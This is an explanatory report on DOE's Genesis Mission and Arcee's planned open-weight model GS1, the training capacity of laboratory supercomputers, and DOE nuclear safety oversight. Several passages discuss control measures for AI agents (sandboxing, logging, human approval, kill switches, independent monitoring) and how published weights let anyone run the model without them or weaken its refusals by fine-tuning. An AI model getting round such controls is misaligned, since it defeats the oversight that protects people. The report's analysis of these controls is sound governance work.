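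Trinity still trailed the leading companies' models on science. A version with added reasoning training scored 76.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2%. GS1 will have to do considerably better than Trinity to count as a frontier model.

Under the plan Arcee AI published, the company finds the computing power, curates the data, pretrains and post-trains the model, and releases it. The laboratories own three of the world's four fastest ranked supercomputers, but the plan doesn't assign the training to any of them. DOE's scientists supply material that has passed the department's release review, define realistic research tasks, design evaluations and check the model's results.

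Much of what the laboratories supply will go into "workbenches", which are copies of real research jobs in the state a scientist might find them. One might hold an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway, and conflicting logs about why it stopped. The model has to plan the work, run the tools, recover when one fails, change its plan if the evidence changes, and write a report that another researcher could check. Scientists then judge whether the conclusion is sound. Laboratories can contribute a lot to workbenches because they have failed runs and half-finished jobs, which rarely appear in published papers or on the web.

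GS1 will use its tools inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a mistake can't damage other systems. Software will record every prompt, tool call, code change and dataset. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model won't get blanket access to DOE's systems. Slides from July by the Genesis Mission (2026) recommend a similar approach for all its agents, with more freedom only as evidence of reliability builds up. The slides also recommend a kill switch, and monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent, for any agent that controls physical equipment.

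These controls are part of the software around the model, so once Arcee publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run GS1 without the sandbox, the records or the human approval. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* partly accepts this by leaving each institution that uses the model to design and enforce its own controls. A national laboratory can do that, but nothing obliges a stranger who downloads the weights to do so. The evaluation before release is therefore the last chance to catch a dangerous ability, and neither Arcee nor DOE has described a test result that would make them withhold the weights.

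Arcee promised to release GS1 by the end of 2026. In early September, the Department of Energy's (2026) contribution portal still listed it as forthcoming. The first outside contributors were to deliver pretraining data by 28 August and post-training material by 14 September, which left about four months for the remaining work. Trinity Large's 33-day training run makes this schedule conceivable, though GS1 is to be more than twice the size.

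GS1 is also the first model in the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider programme that the Department of Energy (2026) launched on 7 August. The department wants other organisations to offer open-weight models, scientific data and versions of GS1 adapted to particular fields, and it expects to take new applications every three months. In September, Arcee was the only partner listed on the portal.

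### Who is the developer?

The arrangement with Arcee fits DOE's wider division of labour with industry. The July slides describe the Mission's models team as combining "frontier industry capability with DOE-specific expertise". The laboratories worked with companies in a similar way before the Mission existed. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems and assessed more than 15,000 answers. One of the goals Thakur listed for the event was to help the companies improve their models.

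DOE has also made such an arrangement with Reflection AI. In May 2026 the company announced a memorandum to provide "the foundational AI layer" for all 17 laboratories, as Hansen reported for MeriTalk. Three months later it had still not released its first open model, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

A model's developer usually means the organisation that trains it and decides whether to release it. By that definition, Argonne developed AuroraGPT and AERIS, Intel developed the Mula models, and Arcee is the developer of GS1, even though DOE presents GS1 as its own first open-weight model. The laboratories still have influence over GS1, because they decide which of their data Arcee gets and their scientists can report that the model doesn't work. But the published plan assigns the release to Arcee and doesn't mention a DOE veto.

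The contract clause that governs safety in hazardous work at a laboratory applies to the operating contractor. Arcee isn't one, and it will train GS1 on computers it has found itself. If DOE wants a say in how Arcee tests the model or protects the weights before release, it has to write that into its agreement with the company.

A laboratory that has a model's weights, however, can become a developer itself. If Idaho trained GS1 further on reactor data and ran the new version on its own machines, Idaho would be the developer of that version. The extra training could give the model new abilities or weaken its refusals, so Arcee's tests of the original would no longer be enough to establish whether the new version is safe to use.

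## Could the laboratories' supercomputers train a frontier model?

The laboratories' current supercomputers could not train a frontier model, at least by the standard of 2025. If Argonne gave its whole Aurora supercomputer to one model for three months, the run would use about a ninth of the compute that went into Grok 4, the model with the largest published compute estimate as of September 2025. Solstice, a much larger machine that Argonne plans, could match Grok 4's compute in the same time. But Solstice was still in early development in July 2026, when Argonne was looking for private investors to finance a centre of that size.

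### From AuroraGPT to Grok 4

Six operations per active parameter per token, the usual rule of thumb, give this total for AuroraGPT-7B, Argonne's largest finished language model, with its 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of well-known models, estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. By that estimate, xAI used about 6,000 times as much compute as Argonne. An outside estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but xAI would still have used thousands of times as much.

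Argonne's later runs haven't closed the gap with frontier models. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7.77 trillion tokens took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely more than AuroraGPT-7B. If the more advanced of the two 20-billion-parameter runs reaches its target of about 4.7 trillion tokens, and all the model's parameters are active, it will use about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 900 times as much compute.

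However, these models are a poor guide to what the hardware can do. At the speed assumed below, all of Aurora could repeat AuroraGPT-7B's training in just over three hours.

### One run on the whole of Aurora

Aurora has 63,744 GPUs, and each can do at most 458 trillion 16-bit operations a second (458 teraFLOP/s), according to Hatanpää and colleagues. A training run achieves only a fraction of this peak, called its utilisation, because the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. When the same team tested the weather model AERIS on Aurora, utilisation ranged from 21.6% to 38.4%, depending on the size of the model and how the team divided it among the GPUs.

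At 25% utilisation, a run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) gives

$$63{,}744 \times (4.58 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.25 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At that rate, Aurora would need about two years and two months to match Grok 4's training compute. Still, 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP could train a dense model with 400 billion parameters, the largest size in AuroraGPT's plan, on about 24 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as AuroraGPT-7B was trained on.

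A more optimistic calculation uses the best AERIS test, which sustained 10.21 exaFLOP/s on 10,080 nodes. Ninety days at that speed would give 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of Grok 4. But a weather map is unusually easy to divide among GPUs, and training AERIS in full would take only about 15 hours at that speed, so the test does not show that Aurora could sustain it for three months with a language model. Allen and colleagues also measured a median peak of about 420 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 8% below the nominal figure, which is another reason for a lower estimate.

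Livermore's El Capitan wouldn't change the answer much. Its theoretical peak in 64-bit arithmetic is about 40% higher than Aurora's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. If it were also about 40% faster at AI training, it too would reach about a sixth of Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, and the weapons programme would have to do without its main computer during that time.

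### Why no run gets that much

Sharing the machines reduces the compute available to a team more than any other factor. Aurora opened to general users in January 2025 with 34 INCITE projects, including AuroraGPT, and 13 from the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. The largest Aurora award among the 2026 highlights, 1.3 million node-hours, provides about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation. That is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so no team could train a frontier model on an ordinary award. But it is 38 times what AuroraGPT-7B needed, so the sharing rules can't explain why Argonne's finished models are so small. The faults and unstable runs that the AuroraGPT team has reported are a better explanation.

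Hardware failures matter less to the comparison, because companies have them too. Allen and colleagues write that Aurora's failure rates are in line with those of other large AI clusters. Failures still slow training, and some are hard to notice. A node can keep running while it produces invalid numbers, which then spread into the model's weights and saved copies. Vooturi and colleagues, the Intel team that trained the Mula models on Aurora, used software that checked every GPU tile for such numbers, stopped the run when it found any, and restarted with a spare node.

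Software for non-Nvidia chips is a bigger handicap. AI engineers mostly write and tune their code for Nvidia's GPUs first. Aurora has Intel GPUs, and it was the first large machine to use Intel's oneAPI software. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for training models, runs on Aurora, but making it run well takes more work. Training requires at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes and won't fit on one of Aurora's 64-gigabyte tiles. Engineers would have to split a model with 400 billion parameters across at least 100 tiles and keep them all exchanging results.

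Intel's team found the standard open-source code for mixture-of-experts models too slow on Aurora and rewrote the critical parts, which made training 35% to 71% faster. The team also found that sending every token to every tile in a group was faster than sending each token only where it was needed, because Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern much better. An outside team would have to find such optimizations itself. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips, so much of this tuning would have to be redone for them.

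Aurora's design also limits its usefulness for training, because its builders wanted fast 64-bit arithmetic for simulations. Its GPUs are only about 14 times faster at 16 bits than at 64, while the 16-bit peak of Oak Ridge's new machine, Lux, is roughly 30 times its 64-bit peak. Lux can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can double the speed again for the parts of training that tolerate the lower precision. Allen and colleagues list 8-bit integers among the number formats for Aurora's GPUs, but not 8-bit floating point.

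### The newer machines

Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026. It has just over 4,000 AMD GPUs and a peak 8-bit speed of 20 exaFLOP/s, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Such chips normally run 16-bit calculations at half their 8-bit speed, so Lux has about a third of Aurora's 16-bit peak with a sixteenth of the GPUs.

The table uses the same assumptions (25% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and the whole machine for 90 days) for Aurora, Lux and the two machines planned for Argonne, Solstice and the smaller Equinox.

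| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | Status | FLOP in 90 days | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel | In use | 5.7 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 4,000 AMD | In use | 2 × 10^25 | 4% |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | Early development in July 2026 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | Early development in July 2026 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 97% |

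Several other machines are on order. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a $1 billion deal between DOE and AMD covers both Lux and a second machine, Discovery. Oak Ridge expects Discovery in 2028. According to Kitamura's Japanese article *AMD、次世代スーパーコンピューターでGenesis Missionを推進* (2026), its AMD chips will support 64-bit arithmetic directly, so it will serve simulation as well as AI. Berkeley Lab is to get Doudna, a Dell and Nvidia machine that DOE announced in 2025.

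Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, will get two systems, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives no chip counts for them, so their place in the table is unknown.

### Solstice

DOE announced Solstice and Equinox in October 2025 as a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). The chip counts in the table come from UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Argonne intends scientists to use the two systems to train new frontier models for open science, according to *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing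 Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora. This goes further than the Genesis Mission order, which contains no request for a general-purpose model.

The companies' headline speed for the pair is 2,200 exaFLOP/s, which sounds like more than a thousand Auroras. That figure is for 4-bit numbers, however, not the 64-bit ones of the TOP500. Divided among 110,000 GPUs, it comes to 20 petaFLOP/s each. The 16-bit speed is about a quarter of that, or 5 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia's headline figures also tend to assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications, which ordinary training doesn't allow, and that leaves 2.5. One run on the whole of Solstice would then give

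$$100{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.25 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4.9 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4's training compute. Solstice could exceed it with 8-bit arithmetic or better utilisation, so the machine would have enough compute to train a frontier model of 2025.

It may also be late, as its smaller companion, Equinox, is. HotHardware expected Equinox in the first half of 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both systems as planned in June, and in July ALCF's *Genesis Mission* described them as "in early stages of development".

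That same month, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build, pay for and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs on its site. Nvidia had agreed to be the anchor partner. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The article doesn't mention Solstice, but the site, chip supplier and number of GPUs are the same, so this may well be Solstice under a new name. If it is, Argonne still had to find the money nine months after Solstice was announced. Congress is unlikely to fill the gap, since both chambers have rejected a much smaller request, $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office.

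### Who controls a machine that a company helps pay for?

Lux is the first working example. Oak Ridge operates it, and AMD supplied most of the hardware and some of the money. The Genesis Mission and AMD each get half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year. TechRadar describes AMD's half as "up for sale", which is consistent with Oak Ridge's account if AMD can sell time to others.

A 90-day run on all of Lux would take about 1.1 million node-hours, well within DOE's yearly share of 1.75 million. But that share does not establish a right to use the whole machine at once. AMD and its customers would have to wait three months, and the run would use more than 60% of the Mission's time for the year. The projects that would lose computing time include a design tool for fusion power plants and river forecasts for the Tennessee Valley, both of which AMD names among the first users.

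The division of computing time at the Argonne centre is still undecided. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the laboratory asked for ideas on governance, user access and how to allocate time, and invited organisations to co-fund or reserve capacity. Investors who put in $6 billion will expect something back, most likely computing time that they can use or sell. If they took half of the GPUs, a training run on the other half would need six months to match Grok 4. An investor could also use its share to train its own frontier model, in which case the model would be trained on the laboratory's land but the laboratory would not be its developer.

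DOE might instead use the companies' own data centres. In October 2026, eleven partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Arcee trained Trinity Large for roughly $20 million, so a tenth of the pledges would cover about a dozen such runs if the partners allowed that use. But credits for using a company's finished models would not help train a new one, and FedScoop doesn't report how much of the $2.4 billion is in such credits.

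### How large is the gap now?

Grok 4 dates from 2025, and companies have built much larger data centres since. xAI planned its Colossus 2 site at about a gigawatt, while Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan together drew 93 megawatts in their TOP500 tests. At 950 megawatts, Colossus 2 would draw about ten times as much power as those three machines combined. 3DTested's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* gives the only power figure for Solstice, 200 megawatts. It is a weak source, but the figure works out to a plausible 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and networks.

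Comparing power use understates Aurora's disadvantage, because newer chips do more work per watt. If a 950-megawatt Colossus 2 had as many GPUs per megawatt as Solstice, it would have about 475,000. At 25% utilisation, they could do about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 40 times what Aurora could. This is only a rough estimate of the compute xAI could use to train one model. A company also needs its chips to serve customers and test ideas, and it may never use a whole site for a single training run.

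Nobody has published a reliable compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the current gap is uncertain. Aurora's best possible run might use a tenth of the compute of the largest company run, or a fortieth. Better training methods could reduce the compute a laboratory needs to match a given model, but companies can use the same methods on larger machines.

### Data and people

The laboratories' advantage is their scientific data and the people who understand it. Companies can't easily buy the raw output of a one-of-a-kind instrument, or the time of a physicist who can tell whether a model's explanation of that output makes sense. This data and expertise should help a great deal with specialised models and with testing general ones.

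Scientific data helps less with the bulk of pretraining. AuroraGPT's plan called for roughly 100 million scientific papers. If the average paper has 10,000 tokens, that is about 1 trillion tokens, whereas a three-month run on Aurora could train a 400-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion. Most of the rest would have to be web text and code, which companies also have and have spent years filtering. DOE's simulations could generate far more data, but a language model doesn't necessarily learn much from billions of similar rows of numbers.

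Staff may be harder to find than chips. A laboratory's operating contractor can pay more than the civil service, but one that belongs to a university, as Argonne's does, cannot offer engineers shares. The group with experience of large training runs on Aurora also looks small. The AERIS paper lists fifteen authors, six of whom also appear on the paper on Aurora's design. Author lists are only a rough guide to staffing, but they suggest that a frontier run would compete with current projects for the same few engineers.

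The laboratories have the least experience in post-training. Companies have done it for many generations of models, and they learn from enormous numbers of users what their assistants get wrong. Argonne has post-trained small models. Laboratory scientists could write excellent problems and grade the answers, as they are to do for Arcee, but using those grades to improve a model without damaging its other abilities is a separate skill. Even a laboratory with exclusive use of Solstice would probably need to hire people with that skill or borrow them from a company.

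## How does nuclear safety work at the laboratories, and how well has it held?

A contractor may run a DOE nuclear facility only after the department has approved a study of what could go wrong there and how to prevent it. The system's best-known failures happened at sites with production targets or deadlines, where DOE's overseers had missed or tolerated the danger. In 2025 and 2026 DOE cut many of its detailed safety rules, while the independent board that reviews its defence nuclear sites shrank to one member.

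### Weapon safety and facility safety

In a nuclear weapon, ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core called a pit. To cause a nuclear explosion, the high explosive must go off evenly around the whole pit. A fire or a fall might set it off at only one point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such an accident would almost certainly not cause a nuclear explosion, though the ordinary blast could still scatter plutonium. Designers must keep the probability of a nuclear explosion in such an accident below a fixed limit. They can use calculations and tests to support the claim that a warhead meets this limit, because its design doesn't change from week to week.

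The hazards in a building where people melt, cut and store plutonium are hard to define because new material arrives, experienced staff leave, and a room may hold different equipment each year. For such buildings, DOE relies mainly on a written hazard analysis and on controls it has approved.

### The safety analysis

Part 830 of DOE's regulations governs these facilities. DOE issued it in response to outside assessments, including one by the National Academy of Sciences, according to DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The requirements are stricter where an accident could do more harm, and strictest where it could hurt people beyond the site boundary.

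The contractor's main task is to write a documented safety analysis. It describes the building and its work, lists the hazards and works through the accidents they could cause. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the analysis to cover every hazard, including non-radioactive ones such as toxic chemicals. For an accident that releases radioactive dust, analysts multiply five numbers:

$$\text{release} = M \times D \times A \times R \times L$$

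Here $M$ is the amount of material present, $D$ the fraction that the accident damages, $A$ the fraction of that which becomes airborne, $R$ the fraction of the airborne material that is fine enough to breathe in, and $L$ the fraction of that which escapes from the building. Suppose a fire engulfs a kilogram of plutonium metal, 0.05% of it becomes airborne, and half of that is fine enough to breathe in. The air inside the building then contains a quarter of a gram of breathable plutonium. The release is 25 milligrams if a tenth of this escapes and 125 milligrams if half does. The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can test with a real accident.

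Analysts estimate the radiation dose that workers and neighbours would receive in an accident, then choose controls to reduce it, such as a cap on the plutonium in one room or fans that pull air through filters. The most important controls become binding operating limits, and DOE must approve the analysis.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the contractor to keep an approved analysis current, and each year to send DOE either a revised version for approval or a letter stating that nothing has changed. Between updates, the contractor must check whether proposed changes raise an "unreviewed safety question", meaning that they could make a known accident more likely or more severe, or cause a kind of accident that the analysis doesn't cover. If a change does, the contractor needs DOE's approval before making it. The same applies if somebody discovers that the original analysis was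 wrong, in which case the contractor must also make the facility safe and tell DOE.

Integrated Safety Management, the five-step procedure in the operating contracts, applies similar reasoning to individual jobs. Suppose a technician has to replace a torn glove on a glovebox, a sealed cabinet where people handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The team defines the job, works out that plutonium dust could escape, chooses respirators and an air monitor, and does the job with those controls in place. Afterwards it records that the glove wore out earlier than expected, so that other teams can check theirs.

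Any worker who finds an imminent danger can stop the work, not just a manager or a federal official. Contractors also report accidents and many near misses to a shared DOE database, so engineers at Idaho can learn from a valve that failed at Savannah River. The database is useful only if people report their mistakes honestly and in a form that others can compare.

### DOE as its own regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses commercial nuclear plants, but DOE mostly regulates its own nuclear facilities. The law describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the department's defence nuclear facilities, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a set of DOE slides (Sosson, 2026).

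DOE must give public notice and take comment before it changes federal regulations such as Part 830, but it can rewrite its internal directives, known as orders, without doing either (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*). Orders contain much of the practical detail, and they bind a contractor once DOE puts them in its contract.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it was increasingly worried about safety at the weapons sites. The Board should have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, with a technical staff and resident inspectors at five sites. It can investigate, demand reports and issue formal recommendations, but it can't fine a contractor or close a building. DOE may reject a recommendation but must respond publicly, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor.

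The Board has still had a good deal of influence. Integrated Safety Management came out of a recommendation it made in 1995. But its influence depends on having members who can issue recommendations and on the department letting them see what is going on.

### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium pits for American warheads from the 1950s. A contractor ran it for DOE, much as contractors run the laboratories, though it wasn't one of the 17. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

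DOE's own conduct was part of the problem. Until a federal court ruled against it in 1984, the department argued that hazardous waste law didn't apply to its weapons plants. In October 1989 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that DOE's award fees at Rocky Flats did not adequately reflect the plant's safety and environmental problems. Rockwell could earn well by meeting production goals while those problems continued. James Watkins, the Energy Secretary, admitted that the department had long treated production and a safe environment as incompatible, and he sent inspection teams to its sites.

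Pit production at Rocky Flats stopped later in 1989 and never resumed. In 1992 Congress let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste law. This ended DOE's near-immunity in that area, but the department kept control of its own nuclear safety.

### The plutonium shutdown at Los Alamos

Los Alamos took over the country's pit work at its plutonium facility, PF-4. Workers there have to prevent criticality accidents, in which too much plutonium too close together starts a chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. Their main protection is limits on how much material they may put in one place and how far apart they must keep separate batches.

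In 2011 technicians broke those limits by lining up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. When a supervisor noticed, staff moved the rods apart by hand, although they should have left the room first. The human body reflects neutrons, so leaning over the rods could have made a chain reaction more likely. No accident followed, but several of the laboratory's criticality specialists left around that time, some because they thought managers ignored their advice.

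Los Alamos's director paused the main work with plutonium in June 2013, and some of it did not restart for about three years. He put safety ahead of the weapons schedule even though this set the programme back considerably, which shows that stop-work authority is real. But federal reviewers had criticised the laboratory's criticality safety long before the pause, and managers had failed to keep the staff who understood the danger. After the pause, the laboratory hired more specialists and rewrote its limits.

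### The release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a DOE repository in a salt bed in New Mexico. Plutonium and americium spread through the tunnels, and a little reached the surface. About 20 workers received small internal doses of radiation.

Packers at Los Alamos had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates supply oxygen and wheat can burn, so the mixture heated until the drum failed. A mineral litter would have been much safer, but the packing instructions called for an organic one. Someone who knew the chemistry should have caught the error when the laboratory revised the instructions, but nobody did.

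DOE's accident investigators concluded in 2015 that the release was preventable. They blamed the Los Alamos contractor for failing to understand and apply the controls in its waste permit, and also criticised federal oversight. An earlier report on the repository found that its safety analysis had become less cautious over the years. Such an analysis can weaken through a series of small revisions, each approved by DOE.

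After a wildfire came close to the site, Los Alamos promised New Mexico that it would remove a large quantity of waste by June 2014. The deadline gave managers a reason to keep the drums moving, though it doesn't explain why anyone chose wheat.

The repository stayed closed for almost three years. NNSA withheld most of the contractor's fee for 2014 and later put the Los Alamos contract up for bids. A new company took over in 2018, although the University of California was a partner in both companies. Losing a contract is a serious penalty, but most of the staff and one of the main owners can remain.

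Pressure on PF-4 has grown since then. Congress has set a target of 30 pits a year by 2030. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), the Safety Board reported in October 2025 that DOE was prioritizing new capabilities at PF-4 over safety work. Improvements to gloveboxes and to fire protection during earthquakes had fallen behind. The Board also objected that parts of the safety analysis rest on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified and are sometimes non-conservative".

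Part of this dispute is about $L$, the fraction of dust that escapes. The Board wants active confinement, in which fans keep pulling air through filters after an accident. DOE prefers passive confinement, which relies on the building to hold the dust in. Some unfiltered air may still escape, so the estimated dose to the public depends on how well doors and walls would seal after an earthquake.

### Do such organisations learn from mistakes?

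Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. According to high-reliability theory, which grew out of their research, accidents are rare because leaders put safety first, systems have backups, and staff practice constantly and report errors without fear. Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable where a system's parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for people to step in.

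Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned that alarm into the order to take off. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were heading for the runway when an officer stopped them. An alarm system meant to protect the bases had created a new danger. Sagan also found that military units had strong reasons to hide or play down such errors, because a frank report could end a career.

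Sagan's evidence comes mostly from military operations, and no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which supports the high-reliability theorists. The accidents at DOE sites fit his argument about incentives better than his argument about complexity. The problems at Rocky Flats were simple enough to understand, and specialists at Los Alamos had described the problem there years before the shutdown. DOE published harsh findings about its own failures at the waste repository, but only after radiation had set off an alarm it could not ignore. Independent reviewers and honest reporting of small errors are important because they can expose a problem before it sets off an alarm.

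### New rules for experimental reactors

In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of all three sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Companies would build the reactors, some outside the laboratories, but DOE, rather than the NRC, would authorise them. Safety staff based mainly at Idaho National Laboratory rewrote DOE's orders for the programme and shared the new versions with the companies. The public did not know about the rewritten orders until Brumfiel obtained copies in January 2026.

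By his count, the new orders were more than 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds. Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages had become one 23-page directive. A shorter rule can be just as strict, but the new orders also no longer required a named engineer to be responsible for each critical safety system. They replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactivity into public sewers with a statement that operators "should" avoid them.

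DOE published the orders in February, after a freedom of information request. It told NPR that the orders would speed up its reviews "while maintaining safety and security standards" (*Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, accused the administration of taking a wrecking ball to nuclear oversight. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had dismissed, doubted that the cuts would save time, because contractors could learn from the detailed rules how to comply.

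The reviewers also work under pressure from above. Each company has a "Concierge Team" whose members report directly to the Energy Secretary and help move its application along. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who led a 2025 DOE meeting on reactor licensing at Idaho, repeatedly played down health concerns, according to records reviewed for ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. When staff raised the radiation from test sites in Utah, he replied that perhaps 70 people lived there. DOE later made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy. All this makes it harder for a junior reviewer to say no to an application, though it doesn't prove that any particular reactor is unsafe.

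### The end of "as low as reasonably achievable"

In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved a more general change, dropping DOE's long-standing requirement that its sites keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and not just below the legal limit. He did so partly to reduce the cost of nuclear energy and partly, he said, to follow the scientific evidence. The orders Brumfiel saw suggest that DOE staff had begun removing the requirement the previous August.

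The NRC has proposed the same change for commercial plants. The dose limits, including 5 rem a year for workers, would stay, though some workers could receive more in special circumstances. In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour with a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonable. Under ALARA, a reactor designer can't tell when the shielding is thick enough. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office until 2024, criticised the secrecy of the new orders but also thinks ALARA is worth reconsidering.

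However, the NRC is keeping its model of radiation risk, which assumes that every dose adds a cancer risk proportional to its size. The International Commission on Radiological Protection puts that risk at about 4% per sievert (100 rem) for adult workers. A year at the 5 rem limit would then add about 1 in 500 to a worker's chance of a serious cancer, and a year at a tenth of the limit would add about 1 in 5,000. The NRC thus accepts that doses below the limit do harm, and the disagreement is over whether a rule should force companies to reduce those doses.

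Industry expects doses to stay low without such a rule. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) reports that companies already avoid work in high-radiation areas because it is slow and expensive. But Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told Brumfiel that operators could now save money by using less concrete shielding and longer shifts. If they do, average doses will rise even if nobody exceeds a limit.

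### New directives for the laboratories

The reactor orders cover only one programme, but Project Velocity, a review of roughly 80 DOE orders, affects the laboratories directly. A Los Alamos manager said its purpose was to speed up work across the nuclear weapons complex, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). DOE released the first results on 13 August 2026 under a new name, the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative.

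Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives that DOE had revised or cancelled, 34 of them in Berkeley's own contract. The changes have come quickly, and Fermilab's contract lists orders on facility safety, quality assurance and accelerator safety dated 18 August, five days after the announcement.

DOE says it removed outdated and duplicate requirements so that scientists can spend more time on research, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*. It also says reviewers had recommended such reforms for more than 30 years. The directors of Livermore and Los Alamos argued that DOE tends to add a rule after each incident and then finds it very hard to remove, as the advocacy group Tri-Valley CAREs reports in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*. They have a point, because a rule can outlive its purpose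 and still take up staff time. But a rule may also be the main record of what an old accident taught, and the people who want to delete it may never have heard of the accident.

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking DOE's inspector general to investigate. The letter counts 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, and warns that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting". If that is accurate, it is the most worrying change, because laboratories can't easily learn from each other's near misses without comparable reports. The letter also asks whether contractors proposed or drafted any of the new language. DOE has acknowledged working with laboratory leaders on the review, so the contractors had at least some say in rewriting the rules that bind them.

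These revisions leave Part 830 in force, so contractors still need an approved safety analysis. DOE has also proposed removing some standards from its worker safety regulation, including some for respirators and welding.

### A Safety Board with one member

The Board would normally have reviewed all this. It needs three members for a quorum, but it fell to two in January 2025, when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). A 2019 law mostly prevents members from staying past their terms (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). Thomas Summers left in October, when his term ended, and Patricia Lee became the only member. She still was in July 2026, and her term runs to October 2027.

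The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. Its staff can still inspect sites and give advice, and before he left, Summers delegated to them the power to demand reports from DOE. But the Secretary no longer receives formal recommendations, which he must answer in public. Only the president can nominate new members, and the Senate must confirm them.

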